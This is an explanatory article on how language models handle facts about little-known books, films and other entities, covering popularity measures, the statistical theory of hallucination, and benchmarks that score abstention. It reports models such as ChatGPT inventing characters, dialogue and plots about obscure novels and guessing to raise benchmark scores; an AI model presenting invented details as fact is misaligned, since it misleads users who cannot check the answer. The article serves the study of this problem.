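# Factual accuracy of language models on little-known books, films and other entities, and how invented details are detected

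## What long-tail entities are and what counts as an invented detail

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes text by predicting one word or piece of a word at a time. It has learned from a great many texts about a president, but from few or none about most named things, such as a novel that went out of print decades ago. It can write about them just as fluently. Researchers use the term "long-tail entity" for a person, work, place or other named thing that few texts mention and few people look up. An invented detail, or hallucination, is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact.

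The literary historian Busby (2025) describes a typical case in *The Dusty Bookcase*, his blog on forgotten Canadian writing. He remembered an exchange at a dinner party in *The Magpie*, a 1925 novel by Douglas Durkin, but could not find the page, so he asked ChatGPT. ChatGPT correctly said that the guests talk about the Great War, but it placed the party in Chapter I instead of Chapter IV and included a Miss Frawley, who is not there. It also said that the war widow Jeannette Bawden, a real character in the book, asks the hero what it feels like to kill a man, a line that appears nowhere in the text. When Busby asked the same question eleven days later, ChatGPT added a family called Loines, who are not in the novel, and gave a character sketch of one Hilda Loines. Busby had just read the book, but someone without a copy could have checked hardly any of this, and nothing in the style of the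 answer distinguishes the true part from the rest.

### Measuring how well known something is

Whether an entity belongs to the long tail depends on what researchers count. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), finds no agreed definition. It includes obscure names as well as small languages, local customs, specialist trades and history that left little trace on the web. For named entities, researchers mostly use whatever counts are available.

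*Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a set of about 18,000 questions, measures popularity by the number of IMDb votes for films, Goodreads ratings for books, and citations for academic papers. For entities in DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, it had no such traffic figures, so it counts the statements that contain each entity. PopQA, the question set of *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), uses Wikipedia page views. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses harmonic centrality, which gives a Wikipedia page a higher score when fewer links separate it from other pages.

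Sun and colleagues then divide each list into three parts. They sort the entities from most to least popular, add up the scores from the top, and split the list where the running total reaches one third and two thirds of the whole. Suppose a catalogue has 20 novels with 9,000 reader ratings in total. The best-known novel has 3,000 ratings, a third of the total, so it makes up the head by itself. The next two have 1,800 and 1,200, together another third, so they are the torso. The remaining 17 novels, which have between 4 and 700 ratings each, share the last 3,000 and form the tail.

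The tail makes up 92% of the books in the Goodreads data and 99.94% of the titles in IMDb. Measured by fact counts, which are spread more evenly than votes, it makes up about 83% of DBpedia. The tail is varied enough to include both novels with 700 ratings and novels with 4, so a model can do passably on "tail" questions while having almost no information about the less popular half.

How often a model's training text mentioned an entity matters more than any of these counts, but most developers keep that text secret. The makers of the OLMo models publish all of theirs, 7.4 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words), so Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) could count mentions directly in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*. For each of five types of entity, they sampled 5,000, kept the 200 with the fewest mentions and the 200 with the most, and compared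 mentions with Wikipedia page views. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, averaged 0.76 over the full set. Among the least-mentioned entities it was 0.10, and about zero for persons and places.

The figure of 0.76 makes page views look like a better measure than they are. The sample includes only the two ends of the list, and two measures that agreed only on which end each entity belongs to would reach 0.75. (With half the entities at each end, the gap between the halves accounts for three quarters of the variance in rank.) Page views can be used to distinguish a famous novel from an obscure one, but they are little help in working out which of two obscure novels the training text mentions more. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) makes a related comparison, between page views and the probability that a model assigns to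 an entity's name. Across 22 models, the correlation averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.51 to 0.85.

Measures of popularity can disagree because they track different things. Page views measure readers, votes measure viewers, and mentions in training text measure what people have written. *The Magpie* is in the public domain, so its whole text could be in a training set even if hardly anyone looks it up. Results also depend on whose popularity is measured. *Information Anxiety in Large Language Models* (2024) defines the popularity of a PopQA question as the average of the page views of its subject and its answer, so a question about where an unknown painter was born can rank as popular if the answer is Paris.

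Test sets also tend to exclude the least-documented entities. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) drew 10,000 entities at random from Wikipedia but kept only those with an article of at least 2,000 characters and at least ten statements in Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database. This excludes a self-published novel with no Wikipedia page, for example, so results from such a set describe the better-documented part of the tail.

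### How a model comes to hold facts

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge body of text. At each position, the training program compares the model's prediction with the word that actually follows. If the model gave that word probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, to make the penalty slightly smaller. The model learns facts as a by-product, because storing the name of a famous novel's heroine in its parameters lowers the penalty on every text about that novel.

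A fact that appears rarely gets few of these adjustments. Badhe and colleagues describe the expected adjustment as proportional to the fact's frequency, and add that for a rare fact a generic continuation often carries a lower penalty than the true one. The method also has no option to leave a blank, because the probabilities of all possible next words must add up to one. After "the heroine of the novel is called", some name has to be the most probable, and for a Canadian novel of the 1920s it will probably be a name that suits such a book.

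This first stage produces a program that continues text. In a second stage, post-training, the developer trains it further on example conversations and on judgements of which answers are better, to turn it into an assistant. The model learns to answer questions at this stage, and it may learn to decline some. Badhe and colleagues report that, on obscure subjects, some models hedge or refuse, and some settle into a generic style of answer that loses the rare details.

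The model does not acquire a list of what it has read at either stage. It answers a question about whether a novel exists by the same word-by-word prediction it uses for a question about the plot. In *What I discovered from ChatGPT*, the novelist Brown (2026) describes asking for a summary, including spoilers, of his own little-known book, *A Little Something to Hide*. ChatGPT gave him a detailed plot in which none of the events were his. When he asked whether it was fibbing, ChatGPT withdrew the plot and said there was no reliable evidence that the novel existed, although it does.

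All this describes closed-book answering, in which the model relies only on what it learned in training. With retrieval, the system fetches documents from the web or a private collection and gives them to the model before it answers. Users cannot always tell whether the system used retrieval, even when the answer cites a source. For example, ChatGPT referred to the ebook site Faded Page while inventing dialogue for *The Magpie*.

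A model can also store a fact in its parameters and still fail to recall it when asked. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the original passage up to the missing name and had it complete the sentence, or asked it a question with the same passage as context. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage, two in each direction (for example, where a band played its first show, and which band played its first show there). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but when they answered immediately, they failed the recall test on between a quarter and a third of them.

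Recall was worst for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro could directly recall 63% of the facts it had stored from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages, against 85% for the most-viewed fifth. It recovered many of the others when it could write out intermediate reasoning first. This is good evidence that some errors about obscure things come from failed recall rather than missing knowledge. But these facts all appear in Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour in training, and it is doubtful that the same holds for a book like Brown's.

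### What counts as an invented detail

To call a detail invented, a checker needs a reference source, the document or database taken as the standard. Checkers usually split a description into atomic claims, statements small enough to check one at a time, such as "the novel appeared in 1931". The description's factual precision is the share of those claims that the source supports. Thousands of claims are too many to check by hand, so researchers mostly use a grader model, a language model that judges another model's answers. Graders do well on short answers. Sun and colleagues found 98% agreement between one grader and human judges on 840 answers. Deciding whether a passage supports a claim is harder, and the grader that Giordano and Razniewski used agreed with people on 84 of 100 such decisions.

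**A false statement** contradicts the source. In answer to Busby, ChatGPT wrote that no character dies during the novel *The Magpie*, but the veteran Jimmy Dyer does.

**An unsupported statement** is one that the source neither confirms nor rules out, so it may be true. Giordano and Razniewski mark such statements as undetermined. They check each entity against its Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents, and estimate that 20 documents contain about 41% of the information in 200. A detail missing from the smaller collection may well be in the larger one, so the verdict depends on the source as much as on the claim. For example, a checker who has the novel can tell that Jeannette Bawden's question about killing is invented, but a checker who has only a short encyclopedia entry on Durkin would mark it undetermined.

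A model sometimes makes **a true statement about a namesake** instead of the entity it was asked about. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4 who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996. It answered Chuck Palahniuk, who did write a novel called *Choke*, but the 1996 one is by Stuart Woods. In Brown's exchange, ChatGPT brought up a better-known British writer also called Craig Brown. These errors are easy to miss because anyone who searches for the claim will find good sources that support it.

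A model **misreports a text** when its summary departs from a document that the user pasted in or retrieval fetched. Bang and colleagues call this intrinsic hallucination, and they use extrinsic hallucination for output that does not agree with the model's training text. By that definition, a model that repeats a mistake from its training text is wrong but has not hallucinated. The distinction is reasonable but hard to apply, because outsiders can seldom inspect the training text. For obscure entities, the definition that checkers can use in practice is the looser one, which covers any false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Critics who dislike how "hallucination" compares a model to a perceiving mind prefer "confabulation" or, after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, "bullshit".

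### Accuracy, error rate and hallucination rate

A model can also abstain, which means that it declines to answer or replies that it does not know. Once it can do that, no single score describes it. Accuracy is the share of all questions that it answers correctly. The error rate is the share of all questions that it answers wrongly. The hallucination rate, as the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis defines it, is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly; Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, give the formula. Suppose two imaginary models each face the same 100 questions:

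| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 20 |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 40 |
| Abstentions | 10 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 20% |
| Error rate | 30% | 40% |
| Hallucination rate (wrong out of not correct) | 30/40 = 75% | 40/80 = 50% |
| Wrong out of attempted | 30/90 = 33% | 40/60 = 67% |

Model A gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones than model B, but it has a higher hallucination rate. The rate covers only the 40 questions that A did not get right, and A guessed on 30 of those. It measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. Someone reading an answer usually wants to know the chance that it is wrong. That chance, shown in the last row, is one in three for A and two in three for B.

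Researchers call all three ratios the "hallucination rate", so two published rates can be compared only if they share a denominator. Sun and colleagues divide wrong answers by all questions, while Bang and colleagues divide by only the questions attempted. One of the two rates in *KGHaluBench* (2026) also leaves abstentions out of the denominator.

How often a model abstains depends partly on its instructions. When Sun and colleagues stopped offering "unsure" as a reply in 2023, ChatGPT's wrong answers rose by 13 percentage points on a sample of 150 questions. In late 2025, Jackson and colleagues told every model to answer only if confident, and the models still behaved very differently. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate, the share of the remaining questions it answered wrongly, of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, had 16% and 26%. That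 works out to about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions for GPT-5 and about 22 for Haiku. A little over half of the answers each model gave were wrong, so Haiku made fewer errors because it answered less often, and its answers were no more reliable.

To do better than that, a model has to abstain on the right questions, which requires calibration. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Confidence can be stated in words or measured from the model's internal probabilities. A poorly calibrated model also declines questions whose answers were in its training text, which Bang and colleagues count separately as false refusals.

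## The statistical theory of why rare facts produce errors

Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model that predicts its training text well will make false statements about some kinds of facts, even if the text contains no errors. The number of false statements depends on how many of these facts appear exactly once in the text. A model that has never read who wrote a certain novel could decline to name an author, but the first stage of training, which teaches it to predict text, works against this.

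### Facts that no pattern predicts

The theory concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. Its example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. Someone who hasn't read about that lunch can't infer it. By contrast, anyone who knows how numbers work can tell that 17 is less than 252,395, even if nobody has written it down before. The authorship of an obscure novel is mostly arbitrary, since little in the title *The Magpie* suggests that Douglas Durkin wrote it.

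New text keeps bringing arbitrary facts that a program has not seen before, so a program that predicts text well must give some probability to unfamiliar statements, such as those about someone's lunch or a novel. It has no way to separate the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous (each birthday has 364 wrong dates), so nearly all of this probability goes to false statements. This is harmless in a phone keyboard, where "sandwich" is a useful suggestion after "tuna", but when the same program writes the whole sentence by itself, it invents the details of the lunch.

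### From facts seen once to facts never seen

The relevant probability is the share of future statements whose facts are missing from the training text. Nobody can measure this share directly, but I. J. Good published a way to estimate it in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose someone writes down the title each time a newspaper mentions a novel, and after 100 mentions, 20 titles have come up exactly once. A mention picked at random from the 100 then has a 20% chance of being the only one of its title. So about 20% of the next mentions should be of novels that are not yet on the list.

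Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated model's rate of false statements is at least this estimate, minus some corrections. They also constructed a calibrated model whose rate is no higher than the estimate, so no general proof could raise the lower bound by much.

The constructed model correctly repeats facts it has seen once, so this is not a claim that models get such facts wrong. The model's errors are all about facts it has never seen, and the facts seen once are used only to estimate how many unseen facts there are.

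### Generating a statement and judging one

The 2024 proof covers models that write without a prompt and never abstain. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended it to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". They published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* in May 2026. Their main step is showing that a calibrated model can generate true statements only if it can also tell them from false ones.

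Take all the plausible statements on some subject, and call the number of true ones *V* and the number of false ones *F*. Now set a quiz. Half the items are true statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are false statements picked at random. The language model can take this quiz if we count every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/*F* as a "true" verdict, and every other statement as a "false" one. Then

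error rate when generating ≥ 2 × (error rate on the quiz) − *V*/*F* − *δ*

Here *δ* (delta) measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all statements above the 1/*F* line and their total probability in the training distribution (the source from which the training text is sampled).

The proof treats the two kinds of quiz mistake separately. A false statement that the model accepts makes up 1/(2*F*) of the quiz, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/*F*, more than twice as much. When the model rejects true statements, it has given each of them too little probability to pass the 1/*F* threshold. A calibrated model still gives the statements below that threshold as much total probability as the training distribution does. The true statements among them can account for at most *V*/*F* of that total, so the rest goes to false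 ones.

The model can only guess on quiz questions about arbitrary facts it has not seen, so it gets about half of them wrong. If unseen facts make up 20% of the subject, the model gets about 10% of the quiz wrong because of them, and doubling that gives 20%, the share of unseen facts.

The argument needs *δ* to be small, and ordinary training tends to make it so. Kalai and colleagues show that if every probability above the line is multiplied by the same factor, slightly more or less than one, and the total is then rescaled to one, the training penalty changes at a rate equal to *δ*. As long as *δ* is not zero, an adjustment of this kind would lower the penalty, and training tends to make adjustments that lower it.

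### The theorem, applied to authors of obscure novels

For questions that each have a single correct answer, chosen at random from a list of possible ones, the theorem gives this floor, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ *S* − 2/*W* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

- The **error rate** is the chance of a wrong answer when questions come up as often as they do in the training text.
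- ***N*** is the number of training examples, each a question with an answer or with "I don't know".
- ***S*** is the singleton rate, the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by *N*.
- ***W*** is the number of possible wrong answers, for the question that has the fewest.
- ***δ*** is miscalibration, as above, with the line at 1/*W*.
- **ln** is the natural logarithm.

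Suppose the questions are all of the form "Who wrote this novel?" The training text answers one such question for every five examples exactly once, so *S* is 20%. Each novel has 10,000 plausible wrong authors, which makes 2/*W* only 0.02 percentage points. Take *δ* as zero. The remaining correction depends on the amount of data:

| Statements of authorship (*N*) | Correction for limited data | Lowest possible error rate |
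|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3 points | no floor |
| 100,000 | 32.9 points | no floor |
| 1,000,000 | 11.8 points | 8.2% |
| 10,000,000 | 4.2 points | 15.8% |
| 100,000,000 | 1.5 points | 18.5% |

With fewer than about 308,000 statements, the right-hand side is negative and the theorem gives no information. Much of this threshold comes from the method of proof. The 2024 version has stricter assumptions, and its corresponding correction at 99% confidence is about 6.2/√*N*, or 0.6 percentage points at a million statements. A training set drawn from the whole web probably contains far more than a million statements about who wrote what, so the threshold is not a serious objection to applying the theorem. More data would help if it lowered *S*, but Kalai and Vempala point out that in many such collections, the share of items that appear only once stays about the same as the collection grows.

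An average error rate of 20% is also a poor guide for someone who asks about obscure books. The best calibrated model in this example names the right author of every novel in its training text, but when it names an author for any other novel, it is wrong 10,000 times out of 10,001.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

The theorem applies to base models, which have been through only the first stage of training. Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it has not seen the answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability *q* of being right, guessing scores *q* points on average and abstaining scores zero, so guessing has the higher expected score even when the model is picking one author out of 10,001.

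"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten benchmarks that influential leaderboards use, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, marks answers out of ten. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 for one with factual errors, so a wrong guess may still score higher than "I don't know".

The effect is visible on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. The newer GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy places o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, even though GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it abstained more often.

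The remedy is an old one, a penalty for wrong answers. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, a wrong answer cost *L* points and "I don't know" earn 0. Answering then earns *q* − *L*(1 − *q*) on average. This is above zero when

*q* > *L*/(1 + *L*)

With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, the threshold is 3/4. At 80% confidence, a model's expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so it should abstain. (The 2025 version gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3, the figure in *Nature*.) Ordinary benchmarks have no penalty, so their threshold is zero.

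Some tests, such as AA-Omniscience, already penalize errors. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to do so too, and to state the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. They tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with a simple method for reducing errors. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice, compares the answers, and abstains if they disagree.

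Under ordinary scoring, the method lowered the accuracy of all four models. GPT-5's fell from 49% to 42%, while its wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%. A developer who wanted the highest accuracy would reject a change that removed two thirds of the errors. When the question stated the scoring rule, the method improved the score of every model at every penalty tested. (With no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

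The choice of scoring rule can therefore decide whether such a method looks like an improvement. The experiment does not show that new benchmarks would make models more reliable, because it did not involve training a model under the new rule. Stating the penalty was not enough to make the models careful. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the double check, so they would have done better by never answering. Benchmarks are also unlikely to be the whole explanation, since developers facing the same benchmarks have released models that differ greatly in how often they abstain, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku.

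### Where the theory fits badly

Rearranging the theorem shows that the error rate plus the miscalibration *δ* must be at least *S*, minus the small corrections. A system can therefore avoid errors by being miscalibrated. Horokh and Rizzo (2026) check the extreme case in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but its *δ* is close to 1 because hardly any real text consists of that reply.

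Miscalibration here means only that the model's output differs from its training text, which need not be a fault. Someone who asks about a novel wants true answers, not a typical sample of web prose. A model that abstains exactly when it does not know the answer could have a large *δ* and still be well calibrated in the usual sense, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right.

The assumption that facts are arbitrary is harder to defend. The theorem assumes that each correct answer is chosen at random, independently of the others, but an Icelandic title makes an Icelandic author more likely, and a publisher's list or a period style narrows the candidates further. Suppose such clues leave 20 candidates for each novel. *W* is then 19, the term 2/*W* rises to 10.5 percentage points, and the floor at a million statements disappears. This happens partly because the bound is loose.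 A model that chose evenly among 20 names would still be wrong 19 times out of 20. But if the clues make one name 50% likely, the model will be right half the time, and the theorem does not cover that case. Kalai and Vempala give a version that allows some unseen facts to be more likely than others, with a larger correction. They also acknowledge that error rates may be lower than their bound in the real world, where one document holds many connected facts.

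Invented references to books and articles are among the best-known errors of language models, but the theory predicts few errors about titles and authors. Authors and publishers want publicity, so these details tend to appear on several web pages even for a minor book, and few of them should be singletons. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge this discrepancy and suggest that the cause may be limited capacity, since a model has to store many facts besides titles. The *Nature* version also attributes the errors to how the model stores titles, because a neural network is less reliable than a database. The finding by Calderon and colleagues that models often fail to recall facts they have stored also points to a cause outside the theorem. The singleton argument probably fits the contents of an obscure novel better than its authorship, since a minor character's name may appear in one review, or only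 in the book itself.

### Innovation without calibration

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that being badly calibrated is not enough for a model to avoid these errors. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training text. Since the theory assumes that everything in the training text is true, every false statement is an innovation. They prove that nearly every innovation is also false.

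Let *K* be the largest number of true statements there could be, and *U* the number of possible statements that the model has not seen. If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, then for any *d* between *K*/*U* and 1, with probability at least 1 − *d*,

rate of false statements ≥ innovation rate × (1 − *K*/(*d* × *U*))

Suppose there are a million true statements and ten billion unseen statements, and *d* is 1%. The bracket is then 0.99, so at least 99% of what the model innovates is false, whether or not the model is calibrated. The formula doesn't include *δ* or the size of the training text, so more text helps only if it makes the model innovate less.

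The result depends mostly on its assumptions. If nothing distinguishes unseen truths from unseen falsehoods, and only one unseen statement in ten thousand is true, then nearly every new statement a model makes will be false. The theory does not account for a model that correctly infers something its training text never stated.

Das and Srivastava's experiments do not settle whether the relationship between innovation rate and hallucination rate holds for modern language models, and they leave that question open. They used n-gram models, a simple older type that predicts each word from the few words before it. One test, which repeats a design by Miao and Kearns, used 10,000 made-up records of people's birthplaces, degrees and jobs. Every new record that a model produced was false, as one would expect of data with no patterns. The other test used 2,350 short customer reviews, and the innovation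 rate closely followed the hallucination rate. But the human and machine judges decided only whether a text could pass for a review, not whether anything in it was true.

They also suggest that their model could include retrieval by counting the documents the system can fetch as part of what it has seen. The model leaves out feedback on which outputs are false, but they expect such feedback could reduce errors even if innovation continues.

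### Whether such errors are inevitable

Some researchers make a broader claim than a minimum error rate for base models. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) summarizes theorems by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, who proved that every language model a computer can run, whatever its design or training data, hallucinates on some computable set of correct answers. They count any departure from the correct answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know", unless that is the correct answer.

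The theorem does not limit how often a model errs, and the questions it gets wrong may be ones that nobody asks. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Suzuki and colleagues responded to this point in 2025 by showing that enough good training data can make hallucinations statistically negligible. But for arbitrary facts about obscure things, enough data would have to include the facts themselves.

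OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, states that hallucinations are not inevitable, "because language models can abstain when uncertain". Kalai and colleagues support this with the example of a program that has a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Because this program never hallucinates, it refutes the claim that every possible system must invent things, but it is useless for any novel that is not in its database.

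The two sides are mostly talking about different systems. A system that has to give a specific answer to every question will get facts it has never seen wrong, except when it guesses correctly. It can avoid these errors if it is allowed to abstain, but for little-known books that could mean leaving most questions unanswered.

The dispute also leaves out how hard it can be in practice for a model to recognize what it does not know. OpenAI notes that this can be easier for a weaker model. A model that knows no Māori can say so when asked a question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to judge how likely its answer is to be right. Models have the same problem with many obscure novels that they know a little about, as ChatGPT did with *The Magpie*.

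## Short questions about obscure facts

Most tests of what models know use questions with a single correct answer, the kind to which the theorem about obscure novels applies. A tester asks, for example, which city the poet Dante was born in, and compares the model's closed-book reply with a stored answer. Only one name, date or number needs checking, so a program or a grader model can mark thousands of replies. The early tests recorded only whether each reply was right, so they counted abstentions as failures along with invented answers.

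### Accuracy and the number of documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how accuracy depends on the amount of training text about a fact. They mainly tested GPT-Neo and BLOOM models, whose training text is public, on questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They used a program to identify the people, places and other entities in 2.1 terabytes of text. They counted a document as relevant to a question about Dante's birthplace, for example, if it mentioned both Dante and Florence.

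The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when its training text contained about 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when it contained about 10,000. These counts overstate how often the text gives the answer. Kandpal and colleagues read one relevant document for each of 300 questions, and only 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer, so ten relevant documents may include only three or four that state the fact. The researchers also discarded questions with no relevant documents, because the program that identified entities had probably made a mistake. The results therefore do not cover facts missing from the training text.

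GPT-Neo models struggled with questions about rare facts because they had trouble remembering the answers, not because the questions were harder. When given the paragraph containing the answer, the models did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, as did people who had the relevant Wikipedia text.

To look for a causal link, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of web text. They then picked 100 questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document relevant to them, about 30% of C4, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The deletion made little difference on questions that had few, because the first model could hardly answer them anyway. This is good evidence that a model learns a well-documented fact from the documents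 about it, but weak evidence about rarely documented facts, since it doesn't show whether a model would answer more accurately if a fact had ten documents instead of five.

More text of the same kind might not help much, because the five text collections that Kandpal and colleagues compared agreed closely on which facts are rare, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Accuracy rose slowly with model size. For questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, extrapolating BLOOM's trend suggests that matching human accuracy would take a model with more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters, over five million times the size of the largest BLOOM.

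### Page views, and when retrieval helped

*When Not to Trust Language Models* used page views to measure popularity, rather than counting documents as Kandpal and colleagues did. Its question set, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions made from randomly chosen Wikidata facts of 16 types, such as a film's director or a person's birthplace. A fixed template turns each fact into a question, which leaves some names ambiguous.

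GPT-3 davinci-003, a leading model of 2022, answered 35% of the questions correctly. On the 4,000 questions with the least-viewed subjects, it answered 19% correctly, compared with 15% for a GPT-Neo model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-3 was probably about 30 times as large, and nearly all of its advantage was on questions about popular subjects.

Some of that 19% was guesswork. A model can often guess a person's nationality from the name, and models tended to answer "red" to questions about colour. On questions about countries and sports, accuracy was fairly high and had little to do with page views. Authors and directors are harder to guess, and on those questions the larger models did worse overall and their accuracy depended more on the subject's popularity. An average over all 16 question types therefore makes models look better informed about obscure novels than they are.

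The same experiment tested retrieval. A search program called Contriever picked one paragraph from Wikipedia, and GPT-3 answered again with the paragraph in view:

| GPT-3 without and with the paragraph | Share of questions | Paragraph contained the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 24% | 83% |
| Wrong, then right | 17% | 88% |
| Right, then wrong | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong both times | 49% | 11% |

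Giving GPT-3 a paragraph along with the question raised its overall accuracy from about 34% to 41%. Accuracy rose from about 51% to 84% when the paragraph contained the answer, but fell from about 22% to 10% when it didn't.

Retrieval helped most with obscure subjects, where GPT-3 alone answered few questions correctly. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model with retrieval beat GPT-3 without it. For popular subjects, the retrieved paragraph gave little benefit and sometimes made answers worse. A system that retrieved documents only for subjects below a certain number of page views reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points better than any system that treated all questions alike.

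### A test that allows abstention

GPT-3 and BLOOM are now several generations old, and current models are much more likely to decline to answer. AA-Omniscience scores abstentions separately. Jackson and colleagues built its original 6,000 questions with a program that drew facts from authoritative publications in 42 subjects, from tax to software libraries. One question requires the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, while "25" counts as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect.

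The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident, and that abstaining is better than a wrong answer. A grader model then sorts the replies into correct (*c*), partially correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) and abstained (*a*). The hallucination rate is *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*), so a partially correct reply does not count as an invention. The main score is an index:

index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

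The index runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer lowers the score as much as a right one raises it, so by the threshold rule a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. The instructions don't give the size of the penalty, so a model has to set its own threshold for "confident".

In November 2025, only three of 36 models had an index above zero, so a model that abstained every time would have come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but Grok 4's hallucination rate was 64% and GPT-5's was 81%. That difference alone put Grok 4's index near zero and GPT-5's at about −10.

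Scores have risen a lot since then. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at one point led the original version with an index of 33, according to Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, leads the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score (the new name for the index) of 67. The two versions are not directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis cut the set to 3,000 questions, removed those that had become too easy, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new version, so an easier test does not explain the improvement.

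### Why the most accurate model can have a high hallucination rate

The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Claude Fable 5.2 gave wrong answers to about 79 − 67 = 12% of the questions. It did not get 21% right, which makes its hallucination rate about 12/21, or 57%. Rounding in the published figures allows anything from 51% to 63%. (The same calculation gives 49% for Claude 4.1 Opus in 2025, close to the 48% that Jackson and colleagues published.)

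The lowest hallucination rates belong to two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, at about 4%. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, describes Carbon's rate as the lowest among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. Its accuracy can't be much above 66% either, because its net score would then be among the top three, which all belong to Claude Fable 5.2. These limits are enough for a rough comparison:

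| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79% | 45 to 66% |
| Error rate | about 12% | 1 to 2% |
| Hallucination rate | about 57% | 4.2% |
| Wrong out of right and wrong answers | about 13% | 2 to 5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 gives more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also far more wrong ones. Which model is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If one wrong answer does as much harm as four right ones do good, Carbon is more useful anywhere in that range.

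A model that guesses sensibly can still have a high hallucination rate. Suppose it is certain of 70 answers out of 100, has a 60% chance of being right on each of another 20, and has no idea about the last 10. If it answers the 20, it gets 82 right and 8 wrong, for a net score of 74 and a hallucination rate of 8/18, or 44%. If it abstains on them, its net score falls to 70 and its hallucination rate to zero. But abstaining would raise its score on Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index, in which accuracy counts for 10% and one minus the hallucination rate for 5%.

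The questions Claude Fable 5.2 did not answer correctly are also probably among the hardest, and it may know enough about many of them to guess plausibly. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%, because it seldom guesses.

A model's size alone does not determine how often it guesses. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) lists guessing rates on the original version as of June 2026, including 28% for GLM-5.2, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 86% for GPT-5.5 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are both large open-weight models, so the gap between them probably comes more from how developers trained them to handle uncertainty than from size.

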